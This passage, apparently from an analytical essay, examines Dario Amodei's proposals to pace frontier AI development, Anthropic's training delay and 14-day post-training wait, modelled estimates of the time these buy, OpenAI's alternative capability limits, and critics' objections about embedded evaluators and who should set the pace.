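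The only step in Amodei's plan that Anthropic would take alone was to admit embedded evaluators, who would have about the same access as employees. Limits on speed would need help from governments, because some agreements between companies are legally difficult. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training.

The essay appeared on a Saturday morning, and by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026), which also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the field, had argued against slowing down. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026) also describes the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as joining Amodei's call. Their support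 did not require any of them to slow down until the others and the government acted.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month. Amodei writes that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. It set no limit on the speed of development, although the companies' leaders had just said that they would slow down together. The White House, which does not want to lose ground to China, may be more responsible for this omission than the companies are.

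When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, Mowshowitz concluded that it would admit evaluators but would not slow frontier development alone. But on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Smaller-scale research would continue. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable.

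Anthropic did not present these steps as applying the lead clause. They go beyond the clause because Anthropic took them without clear evidence that its rivals were far behind. But they also fall short of it, because the clause would have required Anthropic to wait until it could make a strong argument for safety, while this wait ends after 14 days whatever the researchers have found.

### How much time these steps buy

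Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's model of AI progress to study the wait before a company uses a new model in its research. Amodei proposes that the law require this wait to last at least 60 to 90 days.

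| Step | Modelled effect |
|---|---|
| One delay of six weeks in training the next model | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| A 14-day wait after each new frontier model | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| A 60-day wait after each new frontier model | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |

The training delay sets research back by only about 5 to 7% of the delay's length, presumably because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. But it slows research less than one might expect, since researchers keep using the previous model during each wait, and that model is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and their endpoints differ, so they are more useful for comparing a single halt with a repeated one than for predicting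 dates.

These delays are short compared with Amodei's own aim. In September he wrote that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day wait would add about a tenth of a year, and the proposed law, at its 60-day minimum, about a third. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90, when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerous systems. Even if research stopped completely during every 14-day wait, the waits would add only 84 days.

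Lifland's objection is more fundamental. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. In the terms used above, *W* is much larger than *L*, so a company or country that slows down only while it is ahead will always restart too soon. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues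 for it.

Anthropic's steps may still matter as an example. In the experiments on leadership, followers seemed to care whether the leader gave something up, and it is unclear how much Anthropic gave up. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the November essay, Parekh (2026) noted that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost the company much, though they may also have been relieved to see it take precautions.

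On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on OpenAI's behalf. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want companies to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

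A common limit of this kind requires every company to stop at the same point, but the leader gets there first. While the leader works on its safeguards, followers can keep advancing until they reach the limit too. The limit would therefore burden the leader more without anyone having to decide who leads, which avoids most of the problems with Anthropic's clause. It would also have suited OpenAI, which was second in the rankings at the time.

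### Should the company that is winning set the pace?

Karpf objects to Amodei's September plan mainly because of who proposed it. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes and that the three steps are potentially good ideas. But he thinks all three benefit Anthropic, since the government would require competitors to adopt practices Anthropic already has. He also expects Anthropic to revise the steps whenever they get in its way, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

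Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He argued that if Anthropic paid evaluators as well as its engineers, they would depend on the company they were checking, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the likelier precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

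Anthropic's record partly supports him. The company had already dropped its commitment to pause. In November, Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page that it had met its research threshold. The only statement Zinner found was in the prospectus, where the law punishes companies for misleading investors. Anthropic seems to have made the disclosure because of a legal duty to shareholders, when its voluntary policy had not yet led it to do so.

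The best reply on Amodei's behalf is that a company can have a duty to slow down without having a right to set the pace for everyone. Karpf gives good reasons to deny Anthropic that right, but they don't count against the duty, because only the leader can delay the most capable system. If the leader waited for a disinterested party to propose a slowdown, its rivals would have one more reason to carry on. Amodei is also asking for legislation, so elected politicians would make the final decision, and they could consult Anthropic's critics and competitors too.

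The November proposals also weaken the charge that everything Amodei suggests benefits Anthropic. If the proposed waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier of the whole field, a company that is catching up can deploy each new model immediately, while the leader has to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would hold Anthropic back more than any other company for as long as it stayed ahead. Karpf wrote before Amodei proposed the rule and before Anthropic had delayed anything.

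Karpf could answer that Anthropic has imposed a delay of only 14 days on itself, and only after raising its money. That criticism is fair, but it is also a reason to want more restraint from the leader and a law requiring it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to produce a policy framework on the pace of research by mid-January, when its training delay may also end. Karpf's suspicion will be harder to sustain if the framework sets conditions under which Anthropic would keep waiting even at the risk of losing first place, and lets someone outside the company decide whether those conditions are met.
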